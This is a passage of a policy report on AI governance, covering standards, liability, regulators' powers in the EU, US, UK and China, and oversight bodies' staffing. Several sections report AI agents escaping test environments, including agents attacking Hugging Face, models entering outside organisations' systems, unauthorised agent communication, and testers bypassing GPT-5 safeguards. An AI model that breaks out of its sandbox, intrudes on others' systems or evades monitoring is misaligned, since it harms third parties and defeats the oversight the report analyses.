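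Experts mostly recommend changes to process. They want developers to document the capabilities they expect before training, let auditors examine a model's internals during development, and pause to reassess when an unexpected ability appears. These steps don't require agreement on a pass mark, and they would produce the records that researchers need to design better tests. The EU has taken a similar approach in its Code, which requires developers to set thresholds without saying what they should be.

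But a company can follow every procedure and still ignore the danger. Kierans and colleagues report a study of Japan's nuclear industry before the 2011 Fukushima disaster, which found that the industry's governance encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Serious safety problems persisted even though the paperwork was in order. A management standard for AI could easily have the same effect, particularly if the people who write the risk assessments report to the people who want to release the model.

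It makes sense to wait for a mature science of testing before setting fixed pass marks, since a bad pass mark would be hard to change once companies had spent money on meeting it. Waiting makes much less sense for record-keeping, incident reports and halt plans, which cost little and will probably be useful whatever form the tests take. Standards bodies could write those requirements now and leave the tests to shorter documents that a technical agency can revise within weeks. Someone would still need to set at least a provisional limit, because otherwise each developer will choose its own under the competitive pressure that the 272 experts described.

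### How voluntary documents become binding

The EU gives standards legal force mainly through the presumption of conformity. Once the Commission has cited a standard in the Official Journal, authorities presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. As with DO-178C, a company may still use another method if it can show that the method is adequate.

A standard provides a presumption of conformity only once the Commission's citation of it takes effect. On 23 July 2026, BSI, the British standards body, advertised EN 18286 as providing that presumption (*Framework that sets out route for compliance with EU AI Act launches*, 2026). The citation didn't take effect until 14 October, so for almost three months buyers got the text without the legal benefit. BSI had noted in a presentation two days before the launch that the standard wasn't yet cited.

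EN 18286 covers only a company's management system, so following it doesn't create a presumption that a particular AI system is accurate or secure. The high-risk duties the standard supports won't apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

The Code of Practice has less legal weight. According to the Digital Omnibus, codes of practice have "limited legal effect" and give no presumption of conformity. Developers can still show how they comply with the Act by relying on a code that the authorities have assessed as adequate. Those that haven't signed must show compliance another way, so the Code also influences companies that reject it.

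Some US state laws refer directly to voluntary standards. Under a Texas law in force since January 2026, some defendants can use substantial compliance with NIST's supplement on generative AI as part of a defence. California requires the largest developers to publish how they take account of national and international standards in their safety frameworks. Neither law makes following the standards a general obligation. A future administration could also weaken laws of this kind by weakening NIST's guidance.

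A customer can make a standard binding without legislation by writing it into a contract. A supplier that departs from the standard is in breach. Governments buy a lot of software, so procurement could influence developers faster than a new law. But procurement affects only companies that want the contract, and it has little effect on a developer that gives its model away for anyone to download.

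Insurers can exert similar pressure by charging more, or refusing cover, when a company can't show good practice. Kierans and colleagues cite Decker and Rauhut, whose research on the nuclear industry included work with judges, lawyers and insurers. It found that thorough governance records can reduce a company's exposure to lawsuits and make insurance and finance easier to obtain. AI insurers would have even more reason to ask for such records, because they have no history of catastrophic losses on which to base premiums.

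Kierans and colleagues also see a model in the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which limits how much American nuclear operators must pay after an accident. They suggest that a federal body could certify AI developers with rigorous safety practices, with a cap on liability to encourage participation. Developers who would fight a compulsory rule might accept this arrangement. But a cap, like the prospect of bankruptcy, weakens the incentive to prevent very large harms, so the certification requirements would have to be very strict to justify it.

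### Whether American courts already enforce AI standards

Kierans and colleagues claim that voluntary AI standards "already carry legal force" in the United States through negligence law, which holds people liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. If courts treat NIST's guidance as a description of reasonable care, a developer that ignores it could have to pay damages for resulting harm, even though no statute requires it to comply.

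Their main precedent is a 1932 case about tugboats without working radio receivers. Most tugs at the time had none either, but the court still found the tugs' owner at fault, because a radio cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. Following common industry practice therefore does not guarantee protection in court.

Judges later expressed this reasoning as a formula, under which a defendant is negligent if it omits a precaution and:

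cost of the precaution < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a plan to halt development costs $1 million to prepare and would reduce the chance of a $100 billion catastrophe by one in 50,000. The expected benefit is $2 million, so a reasonable company would prepare the plan. If the reduction were only one in 200,000, the expected benefit would be $500,000 and the company could reasonably decline. No one can currently tell those two probabilities apart, so a court applying the standard would also face the difficulty of measuring AI risks.

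Kierans and colleagues apply the precedent to the halt plan in NIST's supplement. They argue that most of NIST's framework should apply to frontier developers, because these companies have money and publicly acknowledge serious risks. A court would "presumably" consider having a halt plan reasonable, given NIST's reputation and its wide consultation. Many frontier developers don't appear to have one, so Kierans and colleagues conclude that many AI companies already seem to be in breach of their duty of care, and that a company without a plan would be liable for any resulting damage.

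American courts commonly admit voluntary safety standards as evidence of what a careful company would do, and juries may give them considerable weight. An AI developer's lawyers would therefore be unwise to ignore NIST's voluntary guidance.

The stronger claim goes well beyond the tugboat case. That court compared the price of a radio with the value of lost cargo, and didn't enforce any voluntary standard. The precedent shows that a whole industry can be careless, but not that a government agency's suggestions define what care requires. NIST also tells companies to apply its framework "as best suits their needs", so a defendant could reply that it did. And if many developers have no halt plan, it's odd to say that having one is accepted practice. The argument then depends entirely on whether the plan is reasonable, which a jury would decide case by case.

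A claimant would also have to prove causation by showing that a halt plan would have prevented the injury, which is hard because a company can write a plan and never use it. If a terrorist misused the model, the developer could argue that the terrorist's crime was the real cause. Kierans and colleagues reply that nuclear operators stay liable for harm done by others when the operators' security is inadequate, and they think AI developers should too. That is a good argument for changing the law, but an American court wouldn't have to accept it today.

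European claimants may find it even harder to use a standard against a developer. The EU's proposed AI Liability Directive would have given them access to documents about high-risk systems, but the Commission abandoned it in 2025. Without those documents, an injured person may not be able to tell whether the company followed the standard.

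## What regulators can compel AI developers to do

The European Commission can order an AI developer to hand over documents, give inspectors access to a model and withdraw the model from the EU market. China's regulators can keep a chatbot from the public until its provider has filed it with them. Neither the United States nor Britain has given a public body comparable powers over AI models, and their testing institutes depend on developers' agreement. However, California requires companies to publish safety plans and report incidents, and New York will from January 2027.

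The table shows what regulators can compel AI developers to do under laws written for AI, as of December 2026. General laws on consumer protection or personal data also apply to AI companies, and some of them let regulators compel more.

| Jurisdiction | Demand documents? | Test a model before release? | Stop a release or withdraw a model? | Stop training? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
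| European Union | Yes | Disputed | Yes | No express power | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California | Only the reports the law specifies | No | No | No | $1 million per violation |
| New York (from January 2027) | Mainly the reports the law specifies | No | No | No | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| US federal government | No | Only by agreement | No | No | None |
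| United Kingdom | No | Only by agreement | No | No | None |
| China | Yes | Yes, for services open to the public | Yes | No express power | Depends on which law the company broke |

### What the EU demands of the most capable models

The AI Act's strictest rules for developers cover general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are capable enough to do serious damage across the EU. A model qualifies if its training uses more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations or if the European Commission designates it, for instance because of its number of users or the tools it can operate. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has passed the training threshold or will pass it, so the Commission may know about a model while it is still in training.

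Article 55 of the EU AI Act sets out the duties (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 55*). A developer must evaluate the model using up-to-date methods, including red teaming, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay", and protect the model and the hardware it runs on from attack. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for these reports, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. But Article 55 sets no maximum level of risk, so a developer is more likely to break the law by carrying out these duties badly than by releasing a model that is too dangerous.

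These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission couldn't enforce them until 2 August 2026. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) points out that a model's release date therefore matters as well as who made it.

### How the Commission can escalate

*How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) describes three increasingly intrusive powers of the European Commission. The Commission can start by requesting documents and information, such as test results or a description of the training data. It needs no evidence of wrongdoing to request them.

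If the documents aren't enough, the European Commission's text of *Article 92* allows the AI Office to evaluate the model itself to check compliance or investigate a systemic risk, after consulting the board of member states. An alert from the Commission's panel of independent scientists can trigger an evaluation. A simple majority of the panel can issue an alert, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts*.

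The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets inspectors ask for a model's source code, its weights, the infrastructure that hosts it, and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. Inspectors who could use only the public version would see the model with its filters on, and might not be able to tell whether the model was safe or the filters were hiding a danger. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logs of the inspectors' work, which keeps the test questions secret.

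Under the European Commission's text of *Article 93*, the Commission can request measures from a developer. It can require the developer to reduce a risk if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern". It can also restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it, and the article requires only that these steps be "necessary and appropriate", though a court would probably expect strong evidence for such harsh measures. A developer can avoid an order by offering commitments, which the Commission may make binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition cases, in which companies often settle by promising to change their behaviour.

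The implementing regulation lets the Commission keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the evidence appears to show a breach of the Act. This is the closest any Western regulator comes to a power to stop a dangerous release, but the Commission cannot use it against a dangerous model whose developer has followed every rule. The Act authorises the Commission to set the procedure for evaluations and fines, and a company could challenge an emergency ban in court by arguing that it is more than procedure.

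A developer can be fined for ignoring what the Act calls a "request". The European Commission's text of *Article 101* caps the fine at 3% of worldwide turnover in the previous financial year or €15 million, whichever is higher. Christoph gives a lower cap of 1% for refusing information or access, but Article 101 has a single cap for all these violations. The difference matters because a developer with something to hide would refuse if that were cheaper than being caught.

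ZDFheute's *Sorge vor Künstlicher Intelligenz* calculates that 3% of 2025 turnover would be slightly less than €400 million for OpenAI and more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company. Basing fines on the previous year's turnover favours companies that grow quickly. If a company's turnover triples in a year, a fine of 3% of last year's turnover is only 1% of this year's. The Act has a higher ceiling of 7%, but this applies to banned practices, such as offering apps that make nude images of people without their consent, as The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports.

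Before it imposes a fine, the Commission must send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply. The EU's Court of Justice can then cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

### What the Commission has done so far

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026, three weeks after it gained the power to do so, according to Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. The requests went to more than 30 companies, including Chinese ones, and covered security, testing by outside experts, and how developers monitor their models after release.

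The European Commission then turned to the summer's incidents, in which AI agents broke out of test environments. A group of OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and an Anthropic model gained access to three outside organisations. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) relays a report that both companies voluntarily handed over documents, which the AI Office found insufficient. On 9 October the Commission convened a special meeting of its scientific panel to discuss the loss of control over models.

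According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026), the Commission sent further questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November. It asked how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. Uuk (2026) writes in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that the Commission also asked how the companies had changed their safety practices, and about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

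Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, told ECO that the companies had filed incident reports, but the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She also said that companies sometimes don't know what their own agents are doing. A duty to report incidents is of limited use when developers don't know what their agents have done, and a larger fine would help only if it made them monitor their agents better.

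Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported in early December, citing anonymous sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that it had sent requests for information and was assessing the replies. The Commission had therefore publicly used only its mildest power, which is to request information.

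Four months is too short to call this a failure. The Commission opened its first case under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, in December 2023, and fined the social network X €120 million two years later. That is quick for a complex case but slow for AI, because a developer that releases a major model every seven months would release three more while the Commission investigated the first.

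Political pressure may slow enforcement further. An EU official told the news agency AFP that Europe's dependence on the United States affects enforcement, and ZDFheute reports that officials aren't discussing a ban on any model. Uuk describes an open letter from campaign groups, researchers and two members of the European Parliament, who want the Commission to be ready to take every step, including evaluations, fines and removal from the market.

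### Reporting laws in California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and places stricter duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, and follow it. They must also publish a report on each new model when they release it. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. This threshold is far below the one in the 272-expert study.

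SB 53 makes a company's own promises enforceable. If a developer's framework says it will not release a model that exceeds a certain danger level, and it releases one anyway, California's Attorney General can sue. But the developer can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, or 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company with a turnover of $40 billion.

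Developers must report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developers to escape monitoring in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone might meet neither condition.

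California goes further than the EU in requiring large developers to send the state summaries, normally every three months, of the catastrophic risks from using their models internally. The state can therefore learn about a model before any customer has used it.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, barred developers from releasing a model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban and brought the law closer to California's. The amended version takes effect on 1 January 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, and allows fines of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

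These laws do not allow officials in either state to test a model or block its release. They may still deter some bad decisions, because journalists, customers and the developer's own employees can compare its conduct with the safety plan it must publish. SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers.

### Agreements and promises in Washington

CAISI, the US government's testing centre, cannot require developers to give it access to their models. In August 2024 its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic that gave it access to major new models before and after release. A developer can decline to renew such an agreement, or can release a model before the tests are finished.

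President Biden's 2023 executive order used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law on industrial preparedness, to require developers of the largest models to report their training plans and safety test results to the federal government. President Trump has since revoked the order, but a later president could try using the same law without waiting for Congress. Companies might challenge such an order in court.

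On 29 September 2026 Trump and the heads of six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" (Associated Press, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, 2026). The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

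Such promises can have some indirect legal effect. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act against companies that deceive their customers, which might include a company that advertised an audit it never commissioned. This power would not cover a company that openly withdrew from the accord, because withdrawing openly is not deceptive.

The US government can also restrict a model's export. ZDFheute reports that the EU's cybersecurity agency waited months for access to models it wanted to test, partly because the United States had briefly stopped their export. An export ban keeps a model from foreigners, but it doesn't require the developer to fix anything or stop using the model domestically.

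### Whether federal law should override the states

In the United States, a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws, and Congress can also bar states from regulating a subject at all. Lawyers call this pre-emption. AI companies have sought it because they would rather follow one set of rules than fifty. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

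The Trump administration then tried to achieve a similar result without Congress, as Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports. The executive order of December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and withheld some broadband funding from states whose laws the administration considered "onerous". In July 2026 the FTC proposed a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override a law like Colorado's AI Act. The privacy group EPIC replied that the FTC has no authority to pre-empt state law.

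Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued over Colorado's AI law, but the state replaced it with a weaker one in May 2026, before a judge could rule. EPIC says the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. The lawsuits may have contributed to the change.

The main bill in Congress is the FRONTIER Act, which Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. It covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. An earlier draft would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The bill as introduced would stop states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose risks, undergo outside audits or report incidents. SB 53 and the RAISE Act deal largely with risk disclosure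 and incident reports.

In November Trahan proposed a "floor" instead, under which the federal law would override weaker state laws but not stronger ones. If the federal law allowed 15 days to report an incident, for example, New York's 72-hour deadline would still apply. But if a state required faster reports about fewer kinds of incident, a court would have to decide whether its law was stronger or weaker overall.

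Lau, Frame and colleagues report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) that Obernolte hasn't accepted the changes and that Trahan may go ahead without him. Democrats won both chambers in November and will take control in January, which makes the floor more likely to become law. But their 56 senators can't overcome a filibuster or a veto on their own.

The industry's main argument for pre-empting state AI laws is cost. The trade group CCIA estimates that pre-emption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). About $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, so nearly all of the estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption adds to the economy.

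Both sides accept a large federal role in catastrophic risk. PYMNTS's *Governors Urge Congress to Preserve State Authority in National AI Framework* reports that governors of both parties agree that Washington should handle risks of national and international scope, while states govern how people use AI in areas they already oversee. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, takes a similar view but opposes the three-year override. "Three years is a lifetime in AI," he said in a debate reported in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026). The states' strongest argument is that a federal law blocking state rules will leave developers with fewer duties than they have now until Congress adds equally strong rules.

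### Testing without legal powers in the United Kingdom

The UK AI Security Institute relies on developers' permission to test their models. In 2024 the government promised legislation for developers of the most powerful models, but Parliament has passed no such law.

When testing is voluntary, a developer may share more with a testing institute than it would with an inspector who could fine it, and the two can agree on a test in days without lawyers. But the developer also decides which model to share and how long the testers have. An institute that needs the developer's permission for its next test has a reason to soften its report on the last one. Voluntary testing is also likely to work best with careful developers, who need supervision least.

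British regulators have compulsory powers in other fields. The Information Commissioner, who enforces data protection law, can demand information from an AI company, order it to stop processing personal data and fine it up to £17.5 million or 4% of its turnover, whichever is higher. These powers are meant to protect privacy and would be poorly suited to dealing with a model that could help someone build a weapon.

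### Filing rules and national standards in China

China regulates AI services offered to the public. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the Cyberspace Administration for any service that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. In practice the filing works much like a licence, because officials can test the service and reject the filing. They can also inspect the service later, and the company must then explain its training data and algorithms. If the company refuses to correct a violation, officials can suspend the service.

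A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes how to carry out the assessment. The company tests its model on at least 1,000 questions drawn from a bank of at least 2,000, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The "T" marks the standard as recommended, but companies have good reason to follow it if they want officials to accept their filing. Standards with the prefix "GB" alone are mandatory, including GB 45438-2025, which has required labels on AI-generated content since September 2025.

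China's standard sets a pass mark, which Western standards bodies have struggled to do. But a pass rate of 90% allows 100 unacceptable answers in every 1,000. That may be tolerable for insults or political content, which the standard mostly addresses, but even one usable set of instructions for growing a pathogen could be too many.

The Interim Measures also exempt research and any use that doesn't serve the public in mainland China, so a company can train a very capable model and use it internally without a filing. Hundreds of services have gone through the filing process, which suggests that a large country can review AI products before release without stopping its industry. This is weaker evidence of whether officials could recognise a catastrophic danger, because they mainly look for other things.

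### Models that nobody has released

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Constantin reports that, according to lawyers, this means the Act doesn't cover testing. Soares (2026), in *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*, found similar doubts among legal experts after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered three real companies' systems during a cybersecurity test. By contrast, Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, says the Commission can evaluate models before release. Article 92 doesn't mention release, so whether the Commission has this power depends on how a court reads the definition.

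A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the Commission won't apply the Act during testing, but that the Act will apply if a model escapes and affects the EU market, as happened at Hugging Face. This would let the Commission punish a developer after an escape. But if the developer's duties begin only then, no regulator can enforce them beforehand, when the developer could still build a more secure test environment.

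Bloomberg's sources suggested another argument, that the incidents could amount to a failure of risk assessment during internal research. Article 55 gives this some support because it covers risks from a model's "development" as well as from its sale and use. The argument is stronger if the model later goes on sale, because the developer then clearly has to account for the risks of developing it.

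After testing a model, a developer might use it internally for months to write code or run experiments before offering it to anyone else. According to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), building a model into the developer's own product counts as placing it on the market. The exception for purely internal processes doesn't cover models with systemic risk. The Commission also counts internal use that is essential to serving customers or that affects people's rights in the EU. It's less clear whether the Act covers a company outside the EU that uses an unreleased model only to help build the next one. Trahan's revised bill would address this case in the United States by requiring disclosure and audits when AI systems help to build new models with little human involvement.

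### Open-weight models and orders to pause

Open-weight models weaken every power that regulators can use after release, because a recall can't remove the copies people have already downloaded. The AI Act exempts some open-source models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk, so their developers have the same safety duties as developers of closed models with systemic risk.

Someone who removes a model's safeguards may also fall outside the rules. Under the Commission's guidelines, a person who modifies a model normally takes on a developer's duties only if they use more than a third of the computing power that trained the original. Removing safety training takes a tiny fraction of that. To prevent people from removing safeguards, a regulator has to act before the weights are public, which makes the uncertainty about unreleased models more serious.

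No authority has a clear legal power to stop a developer from training a model. The European Commission's powers concern the market. It could require measures to reduce a risk, but the AI Act doesn't say whether those could include a halt to training. Chinese regulators can suspend a service. OpenAI's pause in September 2026 was voluntary. Lau and colleagues report that the American business group Leadership Now Project has since called for a government power to halt the deployment, though not the training, of catastrophically risky models.

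Regulators can sometimes use general laws to compel AI developers to act. In March 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and the company took ChatGPT offline there for about four weeks. The authority could act quickly because it already had the power to do so and didn't have to prove that the model was dangerous. But it had power only over the data and the service in Italy, and OpenAI continued its research elsewhere.

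### The case against broader powers

A regulator with the power to stop models will sometimes stop safe ones. Suppose it tests 1,000 models, of which 20 are dangerous, and stops every model the test flags. If the test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones, the regulator will stop 18 dangerous models and 98 safe ones, so about five out of every six orders would be mistakes.

Whether this is acceptable depends on the harm. If each order costs the developer $2.5 billion in lost sales, the 116 orders cost $290 billion. Assuming a catastrophe costs $100 billion, the orders are worth it only if each of the 18 dangerous models would otherwise have had at least a 16% chance of causing one ($290 billion ÷ (18 × $100 billion)). This calculation leaves out customers' losses and assumes that each order removes the danger.

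One reply is to require more evidence before the harshest step. If models had to fail a second, equally accurate test before the regulator acted, about 10 safe models would fail both, and the regulator would still catch 16 of the 20 dangerous ones. The orders would then be worthwhile at a 4% chance of catastrophe. But the second test helps this much only if its errors are unrelated to those of the first. The EU similarly moves from requesting documents to evaluation and then restriction, except in emergencies.

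Critics also worry that rules protect large companies from competitors. A compliance team that costs $10 million a year would take 0.1% of a large company's $10 billion revenue, but 20% of a small company's $50 million. In the debate Keith reports, CCIA's president, Matt Schruers, warned that smaller businesses might withdraw from states where compliance was too hard, but his examples were conflicting laws on age verification, which have little to do with catastrophic risk. The laws on advanced models mostly exempt small firms, through revenue limits like California's $500 million or thresholds for computing power. These exemptions will be a weaker answer to the critics if better training methods let small companies build dangerous models cheaply, because legislators will then have to choose between burdening small firms and leaving some dangerous models unregulated.

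The objection about state power is harder to answer. A government that can inspect, block and recall the most advanced models could use that power to favour its allies, suppress speech or take the technology for itself. China's assessment tests political content, which shows that a safety review can serve other purposes. Lau and colleagues report that in November 2026 Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed Nvidia's directors to reinstate a chief executive who had resigned, and that the board did so. Politicians who intervene in a company's affairs without any statutory power might go further if they had it. Giving the state more power over AI developers could also worsen power centralisation, one of the risks that the 272 experts feared most.

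Supporters of regulation can answer that a few companies already hold this power, and that voters can't remove their directors. They can also point out that the law requires the Commission to give reasons when it demands access to a model, and lets a developer object to an outside expert who isn't independent. Secrecy is harder to defend, because the rule that lets the Commission switch off a developer's logs protects the test but leaves the company with no record of its own if an inspector copies the weights. A log kept by a court or another independent body would protect the test equally well and give the company evidence if something went wrong.

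The checks could be stricter for an order to stop training, because a mistake would be especially damaging. A legislature could let a regulator halt a training run for 30 days on strong evidence of danger, and require a judge's approval for any extension. A mistaken order could still delay a developer by a month, but an official would have to persuade a court to keep a rival of the government's favourite company shut down any longer.

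## Whether public bodies have the staff, skill and access to do the job

The European Commission can demand a model's weights, but it needs staff who know what to do with them. An overseer also needs salaries high enough to keep such staff, computing power for tests, access to unreleased models and internal records, and the ability to finish its work before the developer replaces the model. The public bodies that oversee AI vary widely in how much of this they have.

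### Staff, pay and money

The table uses figures that the bodies or their governments published in 2025 and early 2026. For scale, it includes the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects nuclear plants.

| Body | Staff | Yearly budget |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | More than 125 | Part of the Commission's budget |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | £66 million |
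| CAISI | About 40, if the money pays only for people | Up to $10 million set aside by Congress |
| US Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About 2,800 | More than $900 million |

The estimate for CAISI assumes that each expert costs $250,000 a year in pay and overheads. NIST, CAISI's parent agency, can add money from elsewhere, but $10 million is very little for a body that tests the world's most advanced models.

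The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has about 30 people for each of the country's 94 power reactors, though some of them work on hospital radiation sources or nuclear waste. The EU's AI Office sent its first requests for information to more than 30 companies and has about four people for each, including staff who work on research grants and industrial policy. This comparison overstates the AI Office's shortage a little, because inspectors have to visit every reactor, while one team of testers can examine many models in turn. But reactors change more slowly than AI models, so an inspector who learned the job ten years ago still knows most of it.

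Pay is a large part of the problem. The UK institute advertises technical jobs at up to about £145,000 a year, which is high for the civil service, but leading AI companies offer several hundred thousand dollars plus shares for similar work. The institute has still hired people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, so some experts will accept a large pay cut for work they think matters. CAISI has less room to compete because the general federal pay scale stops at about $200,000. The Commission lacks some of the skill it needs, so in 2025 it invited bids for about €9 million of outside help with testing for dangers such as biological weapons and loss of control.

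Computing power can cost more than staff. OpenAI is spending more than $500,000 a day to search about 50 petabytes of its own records for misbehaving agents, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*. Its models read the records on around 7,000 GPUs (the chips that run AI models). CAISI's $10 million would pay for 20 days of this search. The A$30 million that Australia gave its new AI Safety Institute, according to Otago Daily Times' *Australia full speed ahead on AI train*, would pay for about six weeks.

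A regulator could check a random sample of the records instead of repeating the whole search. If the cost is proportional to the amount of data, checking 1% of the records would cost about $5,000 a day, which even a small agency could afford. The sample would show whether the company's own review was missing a lot, though it would probably not catch a single rare and serious case. The agency would still need the company's permission to see the records, or a law that gave it access.

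### What experts say is missing

Ojanen and colleagues' European panel thought the success of regulation would depend on whether authorities had the resources to enforce it. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Australia data breach reinforces PM Albanese's AI safeguards push* (2026) reports calls from Australian experts for more money and staff for the country's AI Safety Institute, which tests new models, and its Office of AI, which the government created in July 2026 to oversee national standards. Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, told the newspaper that Australia has "no federal oversight of AI models". She wants testers to examine how an agent carries out its task as well as whether it succeeds.

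Johnson's second point means more work for testers. A tester can mark an agent's answer right or wrong in seconds, but checking its method requires reading a record of everything the agent did, which may run to thousands of steps, and knowing enough about computer security to recognise a step the agent should not have taken.

In an earlier Australian study, experts found that no one was in charge of the dangers of general-purpose AI models, according to *As Government Splits on AI Rules, New Report Reveals Critical Gaps* (EIN Presswire, 2025), a press release for the study. By contrast, said its lead author, Greg Sadler, nobody disputed that the medicines regulator should handle AI in medical devices or that the aviation regulator should handle AI in aircraft. The study asked 64 experts in AI and public policy in 2025 how well Australian law dealt with five AI threats, and the vast majority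 found it inadequate for all five. Their top policy priority was access to dangerous capabilities, a threat that 42% of them rated "catastrophic". The study defined that as more than 1,000 Australian deaths a year or more than $20 billion in damage, far below the threshold Saeri and colleagues used.

Hiring more inspectors for the medicines regulator would not fill this kind of gap. A legislature has to give somebody the task first.

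### What a public institute has shown it can do

Several specialists in the 2024 survey on systemic risks doubted that governments should audit AI models themselves. The UK AI Security Institute is the best evidence that a government can at least employ people who can do such audits.

In 2025 the institute's testers found several ways around the safeguards built into OpenAI's GPT-5, as the Australian press release also notes. In 2026 the institute measured how well newer models carry out long cyberattacks, comparing leading closed models with recent open-weight ones. Such tests use a "cyber range", a simulated network in which a model has to complete many steps in order, so the result depends on whether it can keep going and recover from mistakes.

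OpenAI (2026) cited these results in its account of the Hugging Face breach as showing that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol can increasingly sustain complex operations over a long time. It concluded from the breach that this ability carries over to real systems. OpenAI has far more money and staff than the institute, yet it relied on the institute's measurements to explain what its own models had done. That is good evidence of the institute's skill, even if OpenAI chose which results to quote.

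The institute had measured the danger well, but its work did not prevent the breach, because it had no say in how OpenAI ran the internal tests in which the models escaped.

GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity in the attack, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026). Most of the activity came from an internal research model that OpenAI says it never meant to release. An institute that tests models shortly before release would have had no occasion to test that one, however skilled its testers were.

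### Who noticed the Hugging Face breach, and who investigated it

The breach is a fair test of oversight, even though it killed nobody and fell far short of the threshold for catastrophe. A developer lost control of a powerful model, and public bodies had to find out what had happened.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | OpenAI's agents begin communicating without authorisation during training |
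| 7–13 July | The period OpenAI later defines as the incident, including the attack on Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 29 July | OpenAI says that METR and Redwood Research will assess the models' behaviour |
| Late August | METR and Redwood Research publish their findings |
| September | California's attorney general opens an investigation |
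| 1 October | The attorney general serves OpenAI with a subpoena |

Hugging Face, the victim, stopped the attack. OpenAI says its own security team also found the anomalous activity, but Hugging Face had already begun containing the breach and reconstructing events by the time the two teams made contact. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company had reported the attack to law enforcement and was working with outside forensic specialists. Neither company's account mentions a public body noticing the attack.

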